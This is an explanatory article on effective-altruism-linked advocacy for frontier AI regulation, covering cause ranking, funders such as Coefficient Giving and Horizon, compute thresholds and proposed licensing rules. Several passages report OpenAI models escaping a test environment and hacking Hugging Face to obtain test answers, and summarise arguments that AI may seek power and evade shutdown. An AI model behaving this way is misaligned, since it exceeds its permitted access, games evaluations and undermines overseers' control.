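# Effective altruism-linked advocacy for frontier AI regulation: policy goals, criticisms and the debate over thresholds

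## What is effective altruism, and why does it care about AI rules?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, begun around 2009, whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good they can with their money and time. Its early members gave mainly to health charities in poor countries. Since about 2023, groups with money or staff from the movement have also pressed governments for binding rules on the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. Some critics object that such rules would shield the biggest companies from competition, others that the case for them rests on an unusual moral philosophy. In September 2026, senior US officials attacked the movement by name. Lawmakers who accept the case for rules must still decide how to define which models count as the most advanced.

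### Origins and members

In 2009 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, decided to commit a large part of his income to effective charities. That November, he, his wife, Bernadette Young, and fellow philosopher William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, a society for people willing to do the same, according to the society's *Our history*. Members pledge at least a tenth of their income. Sixty-four people joined in the first year, and the society now has 10,797 members, who have given more than $307 million.

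The name came two years later, when seventeen people involved in founding the Centre for Effective Altruism chose it democratically on 3 December 2011, according to MacAskill (2019) in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*. He defines effective altruism as both a research project to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources and a practical project to act on the findings. "Good" provisionally means wellbeing, and everyone's wellbeing counts equally. MacAskill deliberately left out any duty to give, partly so that people with different moral views could take part.

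Many members of the effective altruism movement have nothing to do with AI. For 2016 alone, MacAskill credits the movement with protecting 6.5 million children from malaria with bednets, sparing 360 million hens from cages, and helping to make technical AI safety a mainstream area of machine learning research. These are a founder's own figures, but they give a fair idea of how varied the work is.

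The effective altruism movement's latest survey of itself dates from 2024. Respondents had an average age of 32.4, and 68.8 per cent were men, 75 per cent were white and 70 per cent leaned left, according to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). Ballan summarises some 1,850 responses in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, written for Rethink Priorities, the research group behind the survey. About 70 per cent of respondents rated AI risks a top or near-top priority, and about as many gave global health and poverty that rating. On average, respondents would give 36.6 per cent of the movement's resources to causes that help people in the near term, 35 per cent to causes concerned with the long-run future and 24.3 per cent to animals. Highly engaged members leaned further towards AI. Respondents are volunteers,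 and anyone who feels some tie to the movement may take part, so committed members are probably over-represented.

### How the movement ranks causes

Effective altruists think that the choice of problem may matter more than anything else a donor or worker decides, and they have a method for making it. Coefficient Giving, a foundation linked to the movement, devised the method. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that MacAskill co-founded, developed it further. It has three factors. Scale is how much better the world would be if someone solved the problem. Neglectedness is how few people and dollars the problem already has. Tractability, or solvability, is the fraction of the problem that a doubling of effort would solve. In the quantitative version, which 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* sets out, the three multiply together to give the good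 that one more dollar does:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The terms on the right are scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order, and the intermediate quantities cancel. Suppose the world spends $10 million a year on one problem and $10 billion on another. An extra $1 million raises spending on the first by 10% and on the second by 0.01%. If the two problems are equally large and respond equally to a given percentage increase in spending, the extra money does a thousand times as much good on the first.

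The neglectedness factor is based on the economic idea of diminishing returns. 80,000 Hours' *Want to do good?* compares this to picking fruit, because the first people to work on a problem can take the easiest opportunities. This is one reason the movement began with health in poor countries, where the guide estimates that about $5,000 can save a life.

Because problems differ so widely, 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean a tenfold increase, and adds the scores. Putting unlike things on one scale takes judgement, and 80,000 Hours calls its own exchange rates between them extremely uncertain.

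### How AI came near the top

Longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, changed what "scale" meant. William MacAskill's book *What We Owe The Future* made the idea widely known. Plant's review, *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, gives MacAskill's three premises: future people count, there could be lots of them, and people today can make their lives go better. MacAskill had started with global health. In a 2022 Publishers Weekly interview, *Future People Count*, he described becoming convinced over time that improving the lives of future generations was among the best ways to do good. He spent two years on the book, starting in 2020. Philosophers both inside and outside the movement dispute the view.

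Longtermists think the worst events are those humanity could never recover from. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A plague that killed half of humanity would be a horror for the people alive at the time, but one that killed everyone would also prevent all later generations from existing. 80,000 Hours built this view into its scoring scale, which gives cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 per cent as many points as curing cancer, and cutting it by 1 per cent as many as ending extreme poverty.

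When scale is measured that way, a forecast that AI might cause extinction is enough to rank it above most other problems. 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control*, a long profile of the problem updated in 2026, makes the argument in five claims. First, companies will probably build highly capable systems that pursue long-term goals, because such systems would be enormously useful. Second, these systems may seek power, since money, computers and freedom from being switched off help with almost any goal, and developers cannot yet reliably control which goals a system acquires. Third, they could succeed in taking control from humanity. Fourth, people may build them without enough safeguards despite the risk. Fifth, the problem is neglected and there is useful work to do on it.

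The fifth claim covers the other two factors in the ranking, neglectedness and tractability. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people worked on catastrophic risks from AI in 2022 and now puts the number at a few thousand, about as many as work for The Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity. For tractability, the organisation points to technical research and to policy, including standards, audits and testing. It has ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. That year, it scored AI as over a thousand times more promising than health in the developing world, the lowest-rated of ten areas, according to *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, a page on one of the movement's own sites. The result held only under the organisation's baseline assumptions, which readers could vary by taking a quiz.

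The forecasts show how much the assumptions matter. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, whose report underlies much of the five-step argument, asked a group of researchers to review it and estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. According to 80,000 Hours, their estimates ranged from 0.00002 per cent to more than 77 per cent. The highest was almost four million times the lowest, a difference of about 13 points out of a possible 16 on the logarithmic scale. A reader who accepted the lowest estimate would put AI near the bottom of the list without any change of moral view. Carlsmith's own estimate was 5 per cent, which he later raised to above 10 per cent. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and people with strong forecasting records gave 0.38 per cent.

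Later events have supported parts of the argument. In 2026, OpenAI models under internal evaluation broke out of their closed test environment without being told to and hacked into another company, Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. But 80,000 Hours acknowledges that there is still no substantial evidence of AI systems seeking power unprompted or systematically trying to undermine human control. The claims about unreliable goals and weak safeguards therefore have a good deal of evidence behind them, while the claim about power-seeking remains largely a prediction.

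People can worry about AI risk without joining the effective altruism movement. A 1 per cent chance of killing everyone now alive amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, even without counting future people. Hundreds of AI scientists and other public figures, including the heads of the leading AI companies, signed a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, far more people than effective altruism could have persuaded. Scribner (2026) notes in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that neither Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, nor Daniela Amodei, its president, has identified as an effective altruist, even though the company's early staff and funders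 had deep ties to the movement.

### Why rules, if companies fear disaster too

According to the standard market-failure argument, self-interest won't keep an AI developer careful enough, because it would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe it caused, and it gains from moving first.

For example, suppose that releasing a new model would earn its developer $1 billion but carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that costs the world $10 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $10 billion, ten times the profit. But the developer cannot lose more than it owns. If the company is worth $100 billion, its own expected loss is $100 million, a tenth of the profit, so releasing the model looks profitable. Economists call the part of the cost that falls on others a negative externality, and they make the same argument about polluting factories.

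Competition makes the problem worse. A cautious developer that holds back a model for another six months of testing may lose its customers to a rival, and if the rival releases something just as dangerous, the delay has made nobody safer. 80,000 Hours adds that even a well-intentioned developer may race because it thinks its rivals are more reckless. A rule that binds every developer removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful.

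Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early case for regulation in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper's contributors, who came from universities, think tanks and AI companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, called self-regulation an important first step but thought it unlikely to give enough protection. They also warned that badly balanced rules could stifle innovation. The market-failure argument supports some public intervention if the chance of disaster is more than negligible, but it does not settle whether that should be a licence, a duty to publish safety plans or a stricter law on who pays for damage. A clumsy rule could also do more harm than it prevents.

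A rule can also go wrong by serving the companies it is meant to restrain. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation, or the lack of it, is shaped to benefit the regulated industry against the public interest. An established company may profit from a strict rule that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet, or from a successful campaign to prevent any rule.

### What counts as a frontier model

A frontier model generally means a general-purpose AI model at or near the best current capability, though each law defines the term differently. Anderljung and colleagues defined it more narrowly, as a highly capable foundation model that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Their examples of dangerous capabilities included enabling a non-expert to design and make a new biological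 weapon, and evading human control. Their definition excludes a specialised program that predicts how toxic a chemical is, even if the program is dangerous, because they thought more targeted laws should deal with it.

The word "could" causes the legal difficulty. Many of the duties regulators might impose, such as assessing a model's risks before release, have to start before anybody knows what the model can do. A law that applied only to models with proven dangerous capabilities would impose those duties too late and give developers a reason not to look for such capabilities. A law that applied to every AI model would cover students and small firms whose models pose no such danger. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their definition was too imprecise for regulatory use. A law therefore needs a trigger, a fact that a company and a regulator can both check to determine whether the duties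 apply.

They suggested starting with a trigger based on the amount of computation used in training. Training a model means running a vast number of small calculations that gradually adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, to fit the data. Training computation, or training compute, is the total number of these calculations, usually counted in FLOP. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training compute is easily confused with a computer's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second.

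*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Multiplying that weekly figure by the number of chips gives the total for a week-long training run. At that rate, reaching 10^26 FLOP would take about 530,000 chips running for a week, or 53,000 running for ten weeks. Real training runs take longer because chips rarely work at full speed.

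Two well-known thresholds use this measure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report to the government on models above 10^26 operations. The computation used to train the largest models had been growing about fourfold a year, so the tenfold gap between the thresholds amounts to only about 20 months of growth.

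Heim and Koessler favour a compute threshold because developers can estimate training compute before training begins, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing the model. They call compute a crude proxy for what a model can do and an even cruder one for risk. They would therefore use the threshold as a first filter to determine which developers must notify a regulator and test their models. The test results would then help decide which safeguards a model needs. Lawmakers can also use a capability threshold, based on dangerous abilities found in testing, or an entity-based threshold, based on features of the company such as its revenue or research spending.

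## Which groups are linked to effective altruism, and how close are the links?

Many of the organisations pressing lawmakers to adopt one of these triggers have some tie to effective altruism. Some rely on grants from the movement's donors, some employ people who built their careers in its organisations, and a few openly say they belong to it. A group can have one of these ties without the others, since many charities take a foundation's money without sharing its outlook.

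Supporting strict AI rules does not in itself link a group to effective altruism. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) sorts the people active in US AI politics into six camps and separates the AI safety camp from the "AI populists". The populists also want to restrain AI companies, but their money comes from tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors, and they worry more about who controls the technology than about the technology itself.

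| Group | Money | People | How it presents itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | Mostly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Co-founder Holden Karnofsky also helped to start the charity evaluator GiveWell | A grantmaker with many causes; Moskovitz has identified with the movement |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Launch grants from Open Philanthropy; $11.8 million from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation in 2023 | Its co-founder came from a think tank that Open Philanthropy mainly funded | A training programme with no policy positions |
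| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $11.5 million over two years from Coefficient Giving (2025) | Grew out of Rethink Priorities, which surveys the movement | A think tank |
| Center for AI Safety and its action fund | Open Philanthropy; Survival and Flourishing Fund | Director Dan Hendrycks credits 80,000 Hours with his choice of career | Hendrycks denies being an advocate of effective altruism |
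| Encode | Future of Life Institute; Survival and Flourishing Fund | Began as a student campaign | A grassroots group concerned with many AI harms |
| Future of Life Institute | A very large gift from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum | Co-founder Jaan Tallinn is also a major donor to AI safety | A campaigner on large-scale risks from technology |
| Center for AI Policy (closed 2025) | Survival and Flourishing Fund; nothing from Open Philanthropy | Professional advocates | A lobby for strong laws against catastrophic risk |
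| PauseAI | Survival and Flourishing Fund; individual donors | Largely volunteers | A protest and lobbying movement for a halt |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Open Philanthropy grants, the last large one in 2020 | Older than the movement, with many shared members | A research institute that wants a halt |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It is closer to the "rationalists", a neighbouring community that grew up around the writings of MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. MIRI was founded in 2000, nine years before Giving What We Can. The two groups that want a halt to development are therefore closer to Tallinn's circle than to Moskovitz's, although many people are involved in both.

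### Coefficient Giving's money

Coefficient Giving, which called itself Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is by far the largest funder in the field. It recommends grants, and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, pays for most of them. According to Coefficient Giving's September 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. It committed a further $65 million in biosecurity grants in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026.

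"Fieldbuilding" means recruiting and training people. The post gives no separate figure for policy. The three largest AI grants it lists total almost $300 million over several years, and none goes to a lobbying group. Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving, gets $160 million to study how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, gets more than $70 million, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, gets $68 million.

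The foundation's public grant database is incomplete, so it does not show how much goes to policy. Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, found $324.3 million there for the whole AI programme in 2025, less than the foundation says it committed. Many of the policy grants pay for research. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* reproduces the database entry for that institute's $11,510,081 in funding, which supports work on technical standards, the governance of computing power and international agreements.

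US tax law is part of the reason. Donors to an ordinary charity, a 501(c)(3), can deduct their gifts, but the charity may do only a limited amount of lobbying. A 501(c)(4) may lobby freely, but its donors get no deduction and many foundations cannot give to it. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy who went through the public grant lists in 2025 found only one Open Philanthropy grant to a 501(c)(4), which went to Americans for Responsible Innovation. The same person guessed that direct advocacy received between 1 and 15 per cent of all AI safety money, most likely about $20 million a year. This rough estimate comes from someone who wanted funders to spend more on advocacy, and donors do not publish every political gift. It also excludes think tanks, whose papers can influence a bill without lobbying.

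The foundation is expanding its policy work. In July 2026 it appointed Caleb Watney as its first managing director of public policy, in charge of US AI policy, government relations and a fund for economic growth, according to *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). Watney had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that promotes faster scientific and industrial progress and that Coefficient Giving had supported from early on. Before that he worked at the Mercatus Center and the R Street Institute, which both favour free markets.

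### The group that ran out of money

The Center for AI Policy was one of the few groups to lobby Congress openly about catastrophic risk. It drafted a model law that would have required licences for advanced AI, and in two years its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional aides. It closed in 2025 because it could not raise enough money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had backed it, but Open Philanthropy decided not to.

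Former staff disagree about how much of this was the center's own fault. It hired too quickly, some employees did not suit their jobs, and two members of the founding team left early after disputes about direction. Some funders also thought advocacy was riskier than research, because a clumsy campaign could make AI safety a partisan issue or lock in a bad law. Whatever the reasons, the movement's richest donor let one of the field's most ambitious lobbying groups fail, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a single well-funded campaign for the strictest possible rules.

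### How the Horizon fellowship works

The best-known link between the movement's money and government is a fellowship that places technical experts in Washington offices. It began inside Open Philanthropy, and Good Ventures' grant record, *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*, lists $2,869,940 for the 2022 class. Remco Zwetsloot, who ran the programme, then made it a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute. He had come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank whose main funder was also Open Philanthropy.

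Zwetsloot described Horizon's placement process to the trade newspaper The Chronicle of Philanthropy for *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows first take about ten weeks of part-time training in how policymaking works. They then talk to possible hosts, and a placement goes ahead only if the fellow and the host choose each other. Horizon pays fellows to work full time for their hosts, and each fellow and host decide what the work will be. In 2023, most fellows earned $105,000 a year, recent graduates earned $70,000, and placements lasted one or two years. Placements for the 2026 class ran for six to twelve months, according to *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a notice on the effective altruism movement's website.

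Bordelon's October 2023 Politico report, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, drew wide attention to the fellows by describing more than a dozen of them in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Others went to the White House, the Departments of Defense and Commerce, and think tanks including RAND and the conservative Heritage Foundation.

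One fellow worked at the House Foreign Affairs Committee in support of export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists favour. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, also hosted a fellow. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best chips. His office did not reply when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. National security hawks also want such controls, so Banks may well have supported them without the fellow's influence.

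The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to lend staff to federal agencies while continuing to pay them. Federal conflict-of-interest law covers people on these assignments much as it covers regular employees, so they may not work on matters that affect their own finances or their outside employer's. Congressional offices apply separate ethics rules to visiting fellows. These rules mainly target financial gain and do little about a donor who wants a policy on principle.

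Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that it is improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest, according to the Washington Examiner. He described the arrangement as the AI industry placing its own staff in Congress. That description fits Horizon poorly because its known funding comes mainly from philanthropists, although Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic.

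Horizon answers that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology and lets the host direct the work. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon's fundraising policy rules out money from donors who appear to want particular policy outcomes. The Washington Examiner reported that some fellows have published essays against heavy AI regulation, and a person close to the institute told the paper that fellows hold a wide range of views on effective altruism.

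These answers address whether anyone tells fellows what to do better than they address who becomes a fellow. If a donor pays for experts on AI and biological risks, some of whom hear of the job through the movement's website, more people in government will worry about those risks, even if no one gives them instructions. Many fellows stay on in permanent jobs.

It has also become harder to see who funds Horizon. Its largest gifts in 2024 were $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings. Both run donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose holders recommend gifts. The tax filing names only the organisation that runs the account. Horizon could answer part of the criticism by naming the donors behind these gifts.

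### Bankman-Fried, Anthropic and the label

Many people stopped calling themselves effective altruists after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, so how people described themselves became a much less reliable guide to these ties. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's biggest donors and its most famous member. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. His charitable fund stopped paying grants, which left the movement more dependent on Moskovitz.

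Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the hardest organisation to classify. Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried all invested in it early. FTX's stake cost $500 million, and its sale in 2024 raised $884 million towards repaying the exchange's customers (Fortune, 2025). The personal ties go back further. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge and once shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, who later led Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and joined the company in January 2025. All seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth.

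Yet neither Amodei accepts the effective altruist label. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she was no expert on effective altruism and that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Many effective altruists found this absurd given her history, and some called it dishonest. She has since compared herself to someone who shares some of a political party's ideas without belonging to it, which fits the known facts better.

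Anthropic's governance has moved away from the movement. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a growing share of its board, and eventually a majority. In early 2025 the trust's three members were the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a former managing director of GiveWell, and the head of a charity that GiveWell had long supported. Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026) lists four members as of October 2026: Stubbs, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security, and Neil Buddy Shah, the former GiveWell director. Only Shah has a background in the movement's organisations.

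The trust may also matter less than its formal powers suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, closely examines the company's filing for its planned share sale in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He also thinks the trust looks like a competent governance body rather than one devoted to AI safety.

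The movement may soon receive far more money from Anthropic than it ever put into the company. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, describes enormous sums about to reach nonprofits as the company prepares to sell shares to the public. Separately from the founders' pledges, Anthropic has promised 5 per cent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. At the $2 trillion valuation that Kahn mentions, this would be worth about $100 billion, a hundred times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Much of it could go to causes with no link to effective altruism, including support for workers who lose their jobs to AI.

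Still, a group that hopes for such gifts has some reason to want Anthropic to prosper. Coefficient Giving has tried to avoid a similar problem with its own investments. Under a policy it announced in October 2026, it and Good Ventures by default donate any equity they receive in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, Manifund notes.

Anthropic has close ties to effective altruism through its early funding and its people. But it is also a company with competitors and shareholders, so its lobbying may differ from what the movement's charities want.

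### Tracing influence through jobs and donations

Critics often try to show the movement's influence by tracing chains of past jobs, grants and political donations. Wang (2026) did this in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an October 2026 article in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. Wang alleges a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-enforced slowdown in AI development.

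The investigation covers one week in July 2026. On July 21st, OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the hack by OpenAI's models. Two days later Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced an amended version of his FRONTIER Act. On July 28th, 1,300 employees of the leading US laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organise the letter.

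Some of the links Wang found are solid. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on effective altruism's online forum since 2015 and spoke at the movement's San Francisco conference in 2016. Hedley was also a director of Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to the movement, from 2024 to 2025. Encode names the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters. Readers of the letter might reasonably want to know about both groups' links.

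Other links are much weaker. Wang connects Hedley to Bankman-Fried because Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, but FTX had collapsed more than a year before Hedley became a director at Longview. The case against Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, rests on a past job and a donation. He worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder, Jason Crawford, Wang calls an effective altruist, although Crawford is better known for promoting technological progress. Adler also donated to a political committee that gets most of its money from a group funded mainly by Anthropic. Supporting the same committee isn't evidence that Adler or Anthropic directed the other, and Adler gave money rather than receiving it. Hedley and Adler had also both worked at OpenAI, which may explain their interest in its conduct better than these links do.

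Even a chain of strong links would show only that people had the chance to influence one another. To show coordination, an investigator would need evidence of what they did, such as messages agreeing on a plan or a grant made for the letter before the hack became public. The chains also lead only to a handful of organisers and do not explain why 1,300 laboratory employees chose to sign.

The speed of the two bills suggests that some drafting had begun before the incident, and Obernolte's was openly a revision of an earlier bill. But lawmakers often keep bills ready until an issue has public attention. Wang points out that Anthropic is the second-largest source of Lieu's campaign money and the largest source of Obernolte's. Lieu's office has a more direct tie to the movement's main funder. His former senior policy adviser joined Coefficient Giving's US AI policy team in March 2026, four months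 before the bill, according to Coefficient Giving's *Zachary Atran*. The move doesn't show who wrote the bill or why.

With enough steps, this method can connect almost anyone in AI policy to the movement. For example, Coefficient Giving has funded the Center for a New American Security, so Richard Fontaine, the center's chief executive, would count as another effective altruist on Anthropic's trust.

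Government documents can provide better evidence. Jason Matheny founded CSET, worked in the Biden White House, became head of RAND, and served as an Anthropic trustee until the end of 2023. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes files showing that Matheny, while at the White House, brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET under the 1970 personnel law and assigned him to help shape AI policy. This was a specific decision by a person with close ties to the movement's funders, and it put a former colleague in a position of influence. US policy might have been the same without Buchanan, because other officials had their own reasons to worry about AI. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, told VentureBeat in January 2024 that many officials had been working on AI long before "self-promoted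 'effective altruists'" arrived in Washington. He later led lobbying for the AI Policy Network, which presses Congress to prepare for superhuman AI.

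## What rules have these groups asked for?

In April 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy employee, published twelve ideas for US policy he thought would reduce existential risk from AI. Much of what groups close to the movement have asked for since then appears on his list in some form. The list was his own opinion, not his employer's, and came with many caveats. None of the ideas was detailed enough to enact, and he accepted that some might do more harm than good. He thought the US generally regulates too much, but he made an exception for AI because about half of the field's experts saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

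### How the twelve ideas would work

Muehlhauser wanted the US to track cutting-edge chips and require a licence for bringing large numbers of them together in one cluster. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and a government can count chips far more easily than programs. Under these rules, officials would know in advance who was able to train a frontier model, and a developer could not evade other rules by training on undeclared chips. He also wanted the chips to have built-in security features, which could let an inspector verify what a chip was doing without seeing the owner's trade secrets, cap the speed at which chips exchange data, or switch them off remotely in an emergency. A firmware update could add some of these features to chips already in use, though features in the silicon itself would be harder to disable.

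Companies would need a separate government licence to develop a frontier model, and this would also give officials a way to enforce other duties. Export controls would stop companies from sending abroad any model above a threshold, such as the amount of computation that $1 billion could buy in 2023.

Muehlhauser also proposed some limits on API access. An API, or application programming interface, lets outside software send requests to a model. A rival can collect the model's answers and train a smaller model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. Anderljung and colleagues note that in March 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 on an attempt to recreate ChatGPT this way. Later research suggested, however, that such copies fall short of the original.

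Information security rules would protect models from theft by hackers, intruders and dishonest staff. A trained model is a set of files, and anyone who copies them has the model permanently, without any safeguards the developer put around it. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within a week users had posted the files on several websites.

Muehlhauser wanted strict safety tests for frontier models, some of them run by an independent auditor. Anderljung and colleagues say such tests should find out which dangerous capabilities a model has and how reliably it does what its developer or user intends. They would count a capability as dangerous only if it added significantly to the risk from what people can already do without the model, so weapon instructions that anyone can find in a library would not count. They also warn that auditors need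 enough time, money and access to the model, because a shallow audit can give false assurance.

Incident reporting would work much as it does in aviation, where airlines report near misses as well as crashes. A regulator could keep many reports confidential so that companies would have less to fear from filing them. It could also look for patterns that no single company would see.

Liability rules would clarify when a developer must pay for harm caused by its models, including harm that results from careless security. The prospect of paying gives companies a reason to take care, but only up to the value of what they own, so liability is weakest against the catastrophes that worry effective altruists most. The $100 billion company in the earlier example could pay in full for a $50 billion accident, so it would have to weigh the whole cost, but it could cover only a hundredth of the damage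 from a $10 trillion one.

Muehlhauser wanted a quick way to shut down large computing clusters and training runs in an emergency. The simplest version is a power switch that hackers could not reach because it has no network connection. As far as he knew, most data centres had nothing like this. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act revived the idea in July 2026.

The remaining ideas, which would not restrict developers, were public funding for research on making AI systems safe and understandable, public funding for defensive information security, and a narrow exemption from antitrust law. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, so without an exemption, laboratories that jointly agreed to hold back a dangerous model might be breaking the law.

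### Standards first, licences later

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), Anderljung and colleagues proposed introducing several of the same measures in stages. Experts, companies, academics and consumer representatives would first develop safety standards. Meanwhile, regulators would learn what developers were doing through registration, reporting duties, audits and whistleblower protections. Once the standards were good enough, governments could enforce them by punishing violations or requiring licences.

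Punishment could range from publicly naming a company to fining it or barring it from the market. A licence works earlier and could apply at two stages. A deployment licence would resemble the approval of a new drug, which a company can sell only after proper testing. A development licence would apply before training and might require strong security and a risk assessment. The paper argues that a deployment licence alone may not be enough, because thieves can steal a model before release and a company can use a model heavily without ever releasing it. The US already controls some research this way. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate, and most people who work with certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections.

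The contributors also sketched how test results might determine the terms of release. A chatbot that answers school-level biology questions would need no special restrictions. An assistant that can help design vaccines but also predict which pathogens would escape them might need identity checks on users and close monitoring. If a developer could not reduce a model's severe risks with enough confidence, it should withhold the model, keep it secure and consider deleting it.

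They did not want licensing straight away. They thought it was justified only for the highest-risk activities, and only where other approaches looked inadequate, and that it might burden the models of 2023 more than their risks warranted. They warned that hasty rules could lock in poor standards, hamper safety research and strengthen established companies, and suggested subsidies to help smaller developers comply. Jason Matheny of RAND, by contrast, had already called for a licensing regime. In an April survey that the paper cites, 70 per cent of Americans supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance.

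### Cowen's objections

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, soon published a hostile reply to Muehlhauser's list, *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (Cowen, 2023), on his blog Marginal Revolution. He could accept some of the proposals if officials applied them permissively. He noted that new iPhones also need regulatory approval, and that this has not held them back much. He asked how strict the standard would be for the cluster licences, model licences, security rules and tests, and who would decide.

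The security features on chips alarmed him most. He saw them as "a complete surveillance society" for computers, and asked whether he would still be able to bring a computer in from Mexico. The proposal limits the features to cutting-edge chips, so an ordinary laptop would be exempt, but that limit may not hold for long. Chips keep getting more powerful, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computation. To keep covering every dangerous model, a government would have to keep lowering the threshold, and the rules would eventually apply to machines that many ordinary businesses own.

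Cowen also predicted that controls would drive activity underground. His prediction is more convincing for copied files and small models distilled from large ones, which are easy to hide, than for tens of thousands of chips and their power supply. Licences for big clusters would therefore be easier to enforce than limits on API access or on models that are already public.

His complaint that the fears behind the list had "never even been modeled" was only partly fair. Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report had divided the argument for catastrophe into steps and assigned a probability to each. But its reviewers disagreed so widely that the probabilities seem to be more a record of people's judgements than a test of them. A critic could reasonably ask for more than this before accepting a licensing system.

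Cowen opposed making the supplier of a general-purpose technology liable for harm, presumably because customers can use it for almost anything. We do not usually blame a steel company for a stabbing, for example. Muehlhauser's version of liability was narrower, emphasising careless security and actions that models take themselves. The steel comparison fails for the Hugging Face break-in of 2026, because the developer, not a customer, was using the models.

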